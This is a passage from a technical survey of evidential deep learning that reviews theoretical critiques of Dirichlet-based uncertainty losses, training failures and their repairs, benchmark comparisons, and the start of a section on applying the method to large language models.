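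A comparison can also be unfair when the methods use different underlying networks. For example, Charpentier and colleagues compared their posterior network with a prior network that was much less accurate than the one Malinin and Gales had trained. Using the same underlying network for every method reduces this problem, but each method still needs suitable settings. Hofman and colleagues gave the evidential penalty a final weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet.

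Test results also depend on the uncertainty measure. Manchingal (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that comparisons are difficult because Bayesian networks often use mutual information while ensembles use variance. Hofman and colleagues tested the effect by changing the measure on the same trained networks. Their ensemble's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 90.1% with mutual information but 79.9% with a measure based on disagreement about the most likely class. That measure is zero whenever all ten networks choose the same class, even if their probabilities differ. The choice of measure made almost no difference for abstention.

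This test did not include the evidential network. The network's original experiments used entropy instead of u. Chen and colleagues later found that its detection scores were almost the same with u as with the highest class probability.

### What shared software makes testable

The software package *probly* makes such tests easier by separating four steps: modifying a network, representing its uncertainty, reducing that uncertainty to a number, and evaluating the result. A researcher can then change one step and keep the others fixed. Hofman and colleagues also published their settings and used the same three random seeds for every method in the main benchmark, so others can check whether a poor score comes from the method or from its settings.

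They used the package to test active learning, in which a network repeatedly chooses the next examples for people to label. Epistemic uncertainty should be useful here because it is supposed to indicate where more data would help. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network's average accuracy over the rounds was 62.2%, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary network that chose examples at random. On a table of measurements of handwritten letters, the figures were 17.7% and 93.4%. A gap that large suggests that the evidential network did badly because it failed to learn the task at all, rather than because it chose the wrong examples. The package can run the same evidential network with randomly chosen examples, which would distinguish the two explanations.

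It also includes datasets in which many people labelled each image, so researchers can compare predicted probabilities with the proportions of people who chose each class. Hofman and colleagues checked how often those proportions fell within the range of predictions from an ensemble of ten. The proportions were within range for 27% of a set of MRI scans but only 3% of microscope images of mouse bone. For a Dirichlet network, the equivalent test would be whether a region containing 95% of its distribution includes the annotators' proportions about 95% of the time.

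## What the learned uncertainty means in theory (2022 to now)

A detector only has to rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones, so a good benchmark score does not show that an uncertainty mass of 0.2 is the right size. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets two conditions for a training loss. First, the average uncertainty must never rise as the number of examples grows, and it must fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the second-order distribution must narrow to a single point, the true class probabilities.

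A tally of coin tosses meets both conditions. With W = 2, the uncertainty mass u falls from 0.167 after ten tosses to 0.0002 after 10,000.

Each image in a neural network's training set comes with one label, such as "cat", which is a sample from the class probabilities for that image. A network can therefore learn these probabilities from the labels on many similar images, but no training set contains samples from a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the probabilities themselves. Bengs and colleagues argue that such samples can't exist in principle. The true probabilities for an image are fixed, and a second-order distribution only describes the learner's uncertainty about them.

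### Why averaged losses favour certainty

Evidential networks usually average an ordinary loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, over the Dirichlet distribution. Both losses are convex, so the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Moving all the probability to the mean of the distribution therefore never increases the average loss.

Suppose a coin lands heads twice in three tosses. Adding these counts to a flat distribution gives Beta(3, 2), a wide distribution over the probability of heads. Its average squared error on the three tosses is 0.267. A distribution with all its mass on 2/3 has an error of 0.222, the lowest possible. The loss is therefore lowest when the distribution is completely certain, whether there have been three tosses or 3,000.

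Bengs and colleagues prove that for any convex loss without a penalty, the best second-order distribution is a single point at every sample size, so the loss fails the first condition.

### The effect of a penalty

A penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet distribution prevents the collapse. Its effect is easiest to calculate for the expected log loss, which is another name for expected cross-entropy. Let p be the true class probabilities for an input, π a candidate probability vector and q the distribution over such vectors that the network outputs. The average loss is

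L(q) = E_q[−Σ_k p_k log π_k] + λ·KL(q ‖ flat)

where E_q is an average over q and λ is the weight of the penalty. The flat density is constant, so the KL term equals E_q[log q(π)] plus a constant. This gives

L(q) = λ·E_q[log q(π) − Σ_k (p_k/λ) log π_k] + constant

Apart from another constant, the sum is the logarithm of a Dirichlet density with parameters 1 + p_k/λ. The loss is therefore λ times the KL divergence of q from that Dirichlet distribution, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal:

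α_k = 1 + p_k/λ, S = K + 1/λ, u = K / (K + 1/λ)

The number of training examples does not appear in these formulas. For p = (0.7, 0.3), the optimum depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Parameters | u | Mean for class 1 | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | (8, 4) | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | (71, 31) | 0.020 | 0.696 | 0.609 |
| 0.0001 | (7,001, 3,001) | 0.0002 | 0.700 | 0.611 |

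With λ = 0.1, the network should output (8, 4), as if it had been trained on seven examples of class 1 and three of class 2, even if it was trained on a million. Expected entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, also depends on λ, although the true entropy of the labels is 0.611 in every row.

The optimal u doesn't depend on p either. Suppose a training set contains thousands of cats and three lynxes, all correctly labelled. The loss is lowest when the network gives the lynxes the same total evidence as the cats. If a trained network gives the lynxes less, it has not reached the optimum.

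Shen, Ryu and colleagues derived this optimum in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) and showed that it applies to posterior networks, natural posterior networks and, on familiar inputs, prior networks with reverse KL. The losses for these methods had different justifications, but they all push the network towards the same fixed target.

### One prior for each example

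In ordinary Bayesian updating, the prior counts once and the observations gradually outweigh it. Bengs and colleagues point out that the penalty instead applies to every training example, so it grows in proportion to the data. If the penalty were applied only once for a series of coin tosses, the optimum with log loss would be α_k = 1 + n_k/λ, where n_k is the number of times outcome k occurred. With λ = 1, this is Jøsang's tally with W = K.

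Their simulation illustrates the difference, apparently by accident. They calculated the best second-order distribution for simulated coins, using squared error, and measured its spread by its entropy over 1,000 bins, which can be at most 9.97 bits. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the average entropy fell from 8.2 bits after 100 tosses to 6.4 after 1,000 and 4.9 after 10,000. Yet they conclude that uncertainty does not decrease as the sample grows. Counting the penalty only once gives similar numbers: 8.2, 6.5 and 4.9 bits. With one penalty per toss, the entropy would have stayed roughly constant.

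They also tried to prove that the penalty fails both when λ is too large and when it is too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, when it is minus infinity. The claim that a small λ still allows a collapse to a single point is therefore wrong. The main conclusion still holds, because with any fixed positive λ the optimum never narrows to the true probabilities.

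Bengs and colleagues suggest reducing λ as the training set grows, but then the developer controls the uncertainty by choosing λ. Setting λ to one over the number of tosses would work well for a single coin, but for images the number of relevant examples varies across regions of the data, and a single λ can't match all of them.

### The masked penalty of 2018

The original evidential network needs a separate calculation because Sensoy and colleagues used squared error and removed the correct class's evidence before applying the penalty. The theoretical papers leave out this masking step when they group the 2018 loss with the others.

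If every image of a certain kind belongs to class 1, the masked penalty is zero as long as class 2 has no evidence. More evidence for class 1 always lowers the squared error, so the optimal evidence is infinite and u tends to zero. If the labels vary, evidence for class 1 incurs a penalty whenever the label is class 2. Minimising the average loss numerically for two classes, with the penalty at full strength, gives:

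| Share of labels in class 1 and class 2 | Optimal parameters | u |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | first grows without limit, second is 1 | tends to 0 |
| 90% and 10% | (5.4, 1) | 0.31 |
| 70% and 30% | (1.9, 1) | 0.70 |
| 50% and 50% | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.89 |

Again, the amount of data makes no difference. But unlike the unmasked penalty, this one makes u rise with disagreement among the labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty. This fits Mucsányi and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of uncertainty are almost perfectly correlated in this network. It may also help explain why the network detected misclassified ImageNet photographs well, since ambiguous images cause many of the errors.

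These calculations describe the exact minimum of the loss on familiar inputs. A real network may finish training far from that minimum, and more training data can bring its output on test images closer to it. The theory is therefore compatible with the fall in mutual information that Mucsányi and colleagues observed with ten times as much data.

### Can any loss reward an honest distribution?

A loss for ordinary probabilities is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the lowest expected loss by reporting 70%. If every other report gives a higher expected loss, the loss is strictly proper. Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper.

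Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether a similar loss exists for second-order distributions. It would compare the reported distribution with a single label, and a learner with belief Q would do best by reporting Q. Their theorem for classification states that no loss of either of these types is proper:

- The loss is almost continuous, and it is lower for one report than another exactly when the first gives the observed class a higher mean probability.
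- For some pair of reports, the one that gives a certain class a lower mean probability still has a lower loss when that class occurs. Its losses on the other classes, relative to that class, must also be no higher in total.

Losses that pull strongly towards the flat distribution belong to the second type. For two classes, the conditions imply that one report has a lower loss than the other whichever label appears, so a learner has no reason to give the other report, even if they believe it. For example, someone certain that a coin is fair should report a single point at 0.5, but with log loss and λ = 0.1, the best report is Beta(6, 6).

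For the first type, the proof compares an honest report with complete certainty in one class. It relies on the claim that certainty has the lower expected loss when the honest probability of the other class is small enough. This is false for the squared error of the mean prediction, which meets the theorem's conditions. If the honest mean is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.09 for the honest report and 0.10 for reporting a probability of zero. This loss is proper, so the theorem as worded is too strong.

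However, the loss is not strictly proper, and a simpler argument shows that no loss based on a single outcome can be. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, while another thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both expect heads with probability 0.5, so any report has the same expected loss for both. Therefore, no loss based on one toss can make each person's own belief the only best report. This holds without conditions on the loss's continuity or penalties.

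A second toss of the same coin would distinguish the two beliefs, because the two results would match half the time for the fair coin and always for the other. A dataset with one label per image has no repeated results to compare. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and needs a prior, which influences the answer.

Shen and colleagues object that the theorem covers only losses that compare the network's output with a label. If a developer can construct a suitable target distribution, a network can learn to match it by minimising a KL divergence.

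### Retraining on new data

One possible target for the learned uncertainty is how much an ordinary network's predicted probabilities for a given input would vary if it were retrained on new samples of the same data, each the same size. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) calls the distribution of these predictions the reference distribution. It narrows if more data makes the predictions more stable.

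They do not claim that the reference distribution is the true epistemic uncertainty. The distribution depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser, and it can miss a shared bias, because it is narrow when all the retrained networks make the same mistake. It is still a reasonable standard for a method that is supposed to replace repeated training.

Jürgens and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two classes and one input x. The true probability of class 1 was 0.5 + 0.4·sin(2πx), and all the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where this probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. To get the reference distribution, they drew 100 training sets of each size and trained a small network on each. They then trained networks of the same design to output a Beta distribution, and compared the results with the reference distribution for x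 between 0 and 1, including the upper half of the range, which had no training data.

They compared two ways of using the Beta distribution in the loss:

| | Averaging the loss over the distribution | Taking the loss of the mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | Almost no spread | Spread varied widely between runs on the same data |
| With an entropy penalty, λ = 0.01 | Wider, but far from the reference | More stable, but far from the reference |

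The mismatch was especially large where there were no training data. Other values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.5, did not remove it. In a longer experiment, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, the parameters under the averaged loss were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the optimum is a single point.

A loss computed on the mean prediction fails because it does not determine the spread, so the learned spread depends on the random starting weights. Meinert and colleagues base their critique of evidential regression on a similar ambiguity.

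Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget. Its weight, λ, determines the total uncertainty over the training examples, regardless of how much uncertainty the data leave. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it only proves that some λ gives a wrong answer for some input. The exact optimum explains the simulation better. With log loss and λ = 0.01, the Dirichlet strength should be 102 for all three training set sizes, while the reference distribution changes with the size.

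### Evidential networks as OOD detectors

If the size of u is wrong, something else must explain why u succeeds in some detection tests. Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with an OOD detector that uses a classifier's logits z_k to calculate an input's energy, −log Σ_k exp(z_k). Training the detector lowers the energy of familiar inputs and raises the energy of OOD examples. In an evidential network with α_k = exp(z_k), the sum Σ_k exp(z_k) is the Dirichlet strength S, so the energy is −log S.

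On this reading, λ sets the value of S that familiar inputs should reach. Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values improved detection of four sets of unfamiliar images. With ten classes, this change lowers the optimal u for a familiar image from 0.5 to 0.001, although the images and labels are the same. Detection therefore works best when the optimal u is close to zero for every familiar image.

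They then replaced the KL loss with a plain squared error between log α_k and the logarithm of its target. Detection was about as good, so the Bayesian form of the loss seems to contribute little. In another test, accuracy rose with more training data, but the average mutual information on test images barely changed.

The energy interpretation doesn't explain why unfamiliar inputs should get a low S without OOD examples or a density model. On artificial data with three clusters of points, a network without either of these failed to separate the clusters from the empty space around them.

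The aids were also unreliable on photographs. The prior network's results depended on its architecture, and it detected OOD images better without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values during training. A posterior network with two-dimensional features assigned low evidence to empty parts of the feature space, as intended, but its encoder placed OOD images in the same part as familiar ones, so they received high evidence.

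### Learning from many networks

Shen and colleagues trace these problems to the decision to train only one network. A single set of weights contains no record of what other training sets would have produced. Their remedy has two steps:

- Train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training images.
- Train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their 100 predictions for each training image.

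This is called distillation. Two earlier methods worked the same way, but one used networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, and the other used dropout. The final network still needs only one forward pass, so the extra computation happens during training.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, distillation from the 80% subsets and from ordinary ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than the six other evidential methods, especially on CIFAR-100. Both also ranked wrong predictions better. Shen and colleagues report that, with distillation from subsets, epistemic uncertainty responds properly to the amount of data, but they leave a proof to future work.

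The size of the distilled uncertainty may still be wrong. The subsets overlap heavily, so classifiers trained on them vary less in their predictions than classifiers trained on new datasets would. For a simple average, the standard deviation between 80% subsets is half that between new datasets of the full size. This is easy to correct for an average but not for a neural network. The distilled network is also trained on the classifiers' disagreement only for training images, so its output on an unfamiliar image depends on how it generalises.

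### Is a useful ranking enough?

Defenders of evidential networks mostly accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) applies the approach to search results. It models the chance of a click as the probability that the user looks at a position multiplied by the probability that the item there is attractive, and it learns a Beta distribution for each probability.

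They prove that their objective has the flaw that Bengs and colleagues and Jürgens and colleagues described. A distribution with all its mass on the best-fitting values always maximises the objective. This could hide real ambiguity, because a click rate of 20% for one item in one position fits probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 as well as 0.8 and 0.25. They mention entropy regularisation as a common remedy. Following Meinert and colleagues, they defend evidential learning as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, and report that their method captured uncertainty on unseen data.

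Jürgens and colleagues also think that relative values probably explain the good results in OOD detection. But a ranking isn't enough to estimate how much uncertainty more data would remove, or to fuse the opinions of two networks. Even the ranking needs testing for each use, since Hofman and colleagues found that the original evidential network detected OOD images less well than plain softmax.

Another defence gives u a different meaning. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret the network's evidence as pseudo-counts in a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which each label can count more or less than once. With the penalty above, a label counts 1/λ times. They call uncertainty about the network's weights epistemic, and the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for fixed weights distributional. In their view, u measures distributional uncertainty.

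Liu and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S) when S is large. For Dirichlet parameters (8, 4), the approximation gives 0.042, and the exact value is 0.040. This shows that two measures of the same Dirichlet distribution agree, but not that its S is correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited data. Their interpretation makes the method consistent by dropping the claim that u measures everything the network has not learned.

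Posterior networks seem easier to interpret as Bayesian, because they calculate evidence by multiplying a density by the number of training examples. But the loss still pushes the evidence for every familiar input towards 1/λ. The limit on total evidence does not prevent this, because the encoder can raise the density of the features by packing them more closely. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that OOD scores from evidential networks in general may estimate density in feature space, but they consider this a hypothesis that needs more research.

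### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a way to test second-order predictions against labels, called epistemic calibration. It groups cases by their whole second-order distribution, whereas ordinary calibration groups them by predicted probability alone. A model is epistemically calibrated if the event's frequency in each group equals the mean of that group's distribution.

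Suppose a network predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 200 patients. Among the 100 with low uncertainty (a small spread), 90 have the disease, and among the 100 with high uncertainty, 70 do. The network is calibrated in the ordinary sense because 80% of all the patients have the disease, but it is not epistemically calibrated. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. Here the spread does add information, and the network should have used it to predict 90% for the first group and 70% for the second.

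He also gives an equivalent definition that appears to test the spread itself. If one draws probabilities from the second-order distribution, their average squared distance from the actual rate must equal the distribution's variance. But for an actual rate r and a mean m, this squared distance is always

(r − m)² + variance

The two sides are therefore equal whenever r = m, regardless of the variance. Multiplying all of a network's Dirichlet parameters by ten would not change the means or the grouping of cases, so the network would pass or fail as before.

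With the penalised loss at λ = 0.0001, the optimal mean is almost exactly right and u is 0.0002, so the network would pass with negligible error whether it had learned from a thousand examples or a million. Hoarau found substantial differences between methods with similar accuracy, so the measure can reveal faults that ordinary calibration misses. Testing whether the spread is the right size would require either repeated training sets, as in the simulation by Jürgens and colleagues, or cases where the true probabilities are known.

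## Training failures and their repairs (2023 to now)

Some evidential networks stop learning long before training gets near the minimum of their loss. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, trained one on CIFAR-100 with ReLU and the expected squared error loss. It classified 36% of test images correctly, compared with 76% for a softmax network. They traced the failure to training images for which the network outputs no evidence at all.

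### Images with no evidence

Suppose the raw outputs for an image are (−1, −2, −0.5) across three classes, and class 1 is correct. ReLU converts all three to zero evidence, so the uncertainty u is 1. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each raw output. Here the gradient is zero, because raising the first output from −1 to −0.9 would still give no evidence. The labeled image therefore contributes nothing to training.

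Pandey and Yu call outputs with no evidence for any class the zero-evidence region, and they prove that the gradient vanishes there for all three losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered. The penalty on misleading evidence doesn't help, since it never raises the evidence for the correct class. Training on other images still changes the shared weights, which may move an image out of the region by chance, but this didn't happen in a test with only four training digits. The evidential network learned two of them and produced no evidence for the other two, so its training accuracy stayed at 50%, while a softmax network soon reached 100%.

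Two smoother functions can replace ReLU: softplus, log(1 + exp(o)), and the exponential, exp(o), where o is the raw output. The table gives the gradient for the correct class under the negative log marginal likelihood, or log loss. A negative gradient means training raises the output.

| Function | Evidence for (−1, −2, −0.5) | u | Gradient | Gradient for (−10, −10, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
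| Softplus | (0.31, 0.13, 0.47) | 0.77 | −0.14 | −0.00003 |
| Exponential | (0.37, 0.14, 0.61) | 0.73 | −0.18 | −0.00003 |
| Softmax, for comparison | none | none | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Softplus and exponential activations never give exactly zero evidence, but learning still almost stops when all of the network's outputs are very low. Softmax avoids this because it depends only on the differences between outputs.

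The exponential activation also helps correct confident mistakes. If a wrong class has 1,000 units of evidence and the other two have almost none, the gradient for the wrong class is about 1 with the exponential but only 0.001 with ReLU or softplus.

Pandey and Yu state as a theorem that the exponential activation gives the largest gradients whenever no raw output is positive. Their proof compares only how fast the evidence changes and wrongly treats the rest of the gradient as equal across activations. For outputs of (0, 0, −5) with class 1 correct, the gradient for class 3 is 0.0015 with softplus and 0.0013 with the exponential. The claim doesn't hold in general, though it is a reasonable rule of thumb for the correct class.

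### Rewarding correct evidence

Their remedy adds a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class j:

L_cor = −u · log e_j

Training treats u as a constant in this term. With the exponential activation, log e_j is the raw output o_j, so the term adds −u to the gradient with respect to o_j. In the example, the gradient for the correct class changes from −0.18 to −0.91. The added gradient is largest in magnitude when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

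In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) extended the correction to other activation functions. Their version is −u·o_j when o_j is negative and zero otherwise. They also introduced a function that equals exp(o) for negative outputs and o + 1 for positive ones, so that evidence doesn't grow exponentially. They call it SELU, a name that usually refers to a different function. The table gives test accuracy before and after adding the correction.

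| Dataset | Classes | ReLU, no correction | Softplus | SELU | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.1% | 98.2% → 98.6% | 98.1% → 98.7% | 98.8% → 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19.5% | 95.2% → 95.3% | 95.2% → 95.3% | 95.2% → 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 55.5% | 75.6% → 76.1% | 75.5% → 75.9% | 75.8% → 76.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 33.1% | 90.3% → 90.6% | 90.2% → 90.6% | 90.0% → 90.6% |

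Replacing ReLU accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the correction adds at most 0.6 percentage points. But ReLU doesn't always fail, since Pandey and Yu got 95.4% on CIFAR-10 using it with squared error and no penalty.

The correction matters more when training images are scarce. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of the exponential version from 37% to 47% with one image per class and from 49% to 77% with five. With five images per class, it also raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 63% to 88%, although Pandey and colleagues used the top class probability for this test instead of u.

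Switching from softplus to the exponential changes only the optimisation, because both can produce the same opinions from different raw outputs. The correction also changes what u means. For example, a two-class network might be trained with the exponential, log loss and the penalty at full strength, on data where the labels for a certain kind of image split evenly. Without the correction, the evidence for those images shrinks towards zero and u approaches 1. Training settles at 1.6 units of evidence per class and u = 0.38 with the 2023 correction, and at one unit per class and u = 0.5 with the 2025 version.

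### How strong the penalty should be

If the weight λ of the penalty on misleading evidence is too small, the network produces too much evidence. Pandey and Yu found that a network trained without the penalty gave low uncertainty u for nearly all CIFAR-100 test images, including those it misclassified. Pandey and colleagues then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method. Accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, but u stayed low unless training had included the penalty.

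If λ is too large, the penalty pushes training images into the zero-evidence region. These are CIFAR-100 accuracies with log loss, from the 2023 paper:

| λ | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.01 | 54.2% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 75.7% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 37.6% | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 62.3% |

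An accuracy of 1% is no better than guessing. The correction makes almost no difference at the best setting, but it prevents a collapse when the penalty is too strong. λ still needs tuning, but the correction makes this easier.

A penalty weight that works with ten classes can badly disrupt training with 100. At λ = 1, the exponential version without the correction still reached 98.8% on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. With more classes, the penalty grows faster than the log loss. If training starts with one unit of evidence for every class, going from ten classes to 100 doubles the log loss from 2.3 to 4.6, but raises the penalty from 1.1 to 11.6 because it applies to eleven times as many wrong classes.

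Squared error makes the problem worse because it can't exceed 2, so the penalty soon outweighs it. On CIFAR-100, a λ of 0.001 cut the accuracy of the exponential version from 75.7% to 43.0%, and 0.01 cut it to 1.0%. With the correction, accuracy stayed above 75% in both cases. Sensoy and colleagues preferred squared error, but they had tested it on at most ten classes.

Pandey and Yu also counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images still had a u of at least 0.99 after 200 passes with log loss and λ = 1. The count was 50,000 with ReLU, 48,318 with the exponential, 29,483 with softplus and 30 with the correction. Softplus did better than the exponential, although the theory suggests the opposite ranking. The exponential probably lost its advantage because it amplifies the gradients of both the penalty and the loss.

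Calibration error can hide such a collapse, so a developer who chose λ by calibration error alone could pick a network that had barely learned. In the 2025 experiments at λ = 1, the uncorrected network classified 34% of CIFAR-100 correctly, yet its expected calibration error was 1.6% because its confidence was about as low as its accuracy. The corrected network was right about 70% of the time but had a calibration error of 26%, because its confidence was far below its accuracy.

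### Weighting classes by Fisher information

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that squared error hinders the learning of evidence for ambiguous images, because it penalises the other classes too heavily. Their method, I-EDL, gives each class its own weight in the loss. The weight comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much a distribution changes when one of its parameters changes slightly. An extra unit of evidence changes a flat Dirichlet distribution a great deal and a concentrated one very little, so the weight falls as evidence grows. The loss is

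Σ_k ψ₁(α_k)·[(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)] − λ₁·log|I(α)| + λ₂·KL

where ψ₁, the trigamma function, is the derivative of the digamma function, |I(α)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, and KL is the usual penalty. The determinant shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the middle term discourages excessive evidence.

For the evidence (8, 1, 0), the weights are 0.12, 0.64 and 1.64. If class 1 is correct, its share of the squared-error loss falls from 60% to 16%. Training then puts less emphasis on adding evidence to a class that already has plenty and more on correcting the remaining probabilities. These weights change which outputs minimise the loss, so the evidence doesn't mean the same as in the original network. Deng and colleagues note that the method doesn't apply directly to regression.

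### Changing the prior weight

In a method called relaxed EDL, or R-EDL, Chen and colleagues treat the prior weight W as a setting to tune instead of fixing it at K. R-EDL also drops the variance term, which leaves

p_k = (e_k + W/K) / (Σ_j e_j + W), loss = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)²

W determines how much the predicted probability depends on the total amount of evidence as well as on its proportions across classes. The table gives the top class's probability in a three-class problem.

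| W | Evidence (8, 1, 0) | Evidence (80, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

A tuned W is the value that worked best on held-out data, so it no longer expresses how many observations the base rate is worth. This makes u = W/S arbitrary too. Without the variance term, the loss depends only on the mean prediction, so it no longer determines u when the labels in a two-class problem split evenly. A later version, Re-EDL, also drops the KL penalty.

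Liu and colleagues let W depend on the evidence. In their generalised method, GEDL, the total evidence E gives

W = (K + C·K·E) / (1 + K·E)

with C = 0.5 in their experiments. As in the compromise that Jøsang and others proposed in 2022, W starts at K and falls as evidence arrives, here towards C. For ten classes, this gives:

| Total evidence | W | S | u | u with W fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
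| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.36 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 10.59 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 100.51 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

The prior quickly loses its influence, as intended. However, the first unit of evidence lowers both the uncertainty mass u and the Dirichlet strength S. In Jøsang's calculus with a fixed prior weight W, a lower u always means a larger S, so under this repair that relationship does not hold when evidence is scarce.

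GEDL also restores the KL penalty on all classes, including the correct one, and weights it by 1/τ, where τ is 100 divided by a running total of the average Dirichlet strength, with a minimum of 1. By the end of training, τ is 1 and the loss is lowest when each image receives one unit of evidence. With ten classes, the top probability would then be only 48%. Yet Liu and colleagues report 90% accuracy and a calibration error below 5%, which would be impossible with such low confidence. The trained network must have been far from the minimum that the Bayesian derivation describes.

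Their account places the other repairs in the same scheme, as different choices of prior weight, evidence strength and loss. Pandey and Yu's correction applies to every training image and is strongest where the network has no evidence, but the account describes it less exactly, as strengthening the evidence for correctly classified images.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 measured the effect of adding GEDL's three changes one at a time. Applying the penalty to all classes lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 86.8% but raised the detection score for house numbers from 86.0% to 87.3%. Adding the schedule for τ raised accuracy to 89.4% and the detection score to 89.2%, and adding the variable W raised them to 90.8% and 93.6%.

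### Scores on the same task

Liu and colleagues also compared GEDL with two other recent repairs, both of which change what the output means. DAEDL (2024) is density-aware, meaning its evidence depends on how common similar inputs were in training. F-EDL (2025) replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one. A Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all at least 1 has at most one peak, so it can't represent the view that an image is either clearly a cat or clearly a dog.

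The scores below are for CIFAR-10. Detection scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, with familiar images as the positive class. RED is Pandey and Yu's network with the correction.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers, by u | House numbers, by top probability | CIFAR-100, by u | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.6% | 79.1% | 78.9% | 84.2% | 12.9% |
| I-EDL | 89.2% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 38.6% |
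| R-EDL | 90.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 5.3% |
| RED | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 84.6% | 5.0% |
| DAEDL | 90.1% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 4.4% |
| F-EDL | 91.3% | 61.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 4.1% |
| GEDL | 90.2% | 92.6% | 89.3% | 85.4% | 4.6% |

Liu and colleagues took the accuracy and detection scores for the original network, I-EDL and R-EDL from the original papers or from released networks. They trained RED, DAEDL and F-EDL themselves, so the scores for those three methods come from a competitor. GEDL's lead over RED on house numbers is also uncertain, because its score has a standard deviation of 6 points over five runs. F-EDL may score poorly by u partly because the comparison calculates u from a Dirichlet strength, although F-EDL doesn't use an ordinary Dirichlet distribution.

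Every repair raises accuracy by at least five points, which supports the view that the original network was poorly trained. The uncertainty mass, u, improves less consistently. For four of the seven methods, ranking images by u scores within 0.2 points of ranking them by the top probability on house numbers, so the second-order distribution adds almost nothing to the ranking. I-EDL ranks images better than the original network, but its calibration error is three times as high.

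The comparison doesn't include plain softmax, which outperformed the original evidential network in independent benchmarks. Pandey and Yu did include softmax in a test on CIFAR-100, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 74.3% with ReLU, 80.6% with softplus, 86.7% with softmax, 88.0% with the exponential and 88.3% with the correction. In this test, the repairs took the evidential network from well below softmax to 1.6 points above it.

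## Evidential uncertainty for large language models (2024 to now)

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it is a classifier with 100 times as many classes as ImageNet. The classes also aren't mutually exclusive, because several next tokens can be equally good.

Evidential networks usually set the prior weight W to the number of classes K, so the same amount of evidence leaves more uncertainty when there are more classes. With a total of 1,000 units of evidence, the uncertainty mass u is 0.004 for a question with four answer options, but 0.99 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Jøsang's usual W of 2 would give 0.002 in both cases, but researchers have mostly kept W = K and reduced the number of candidates instead.

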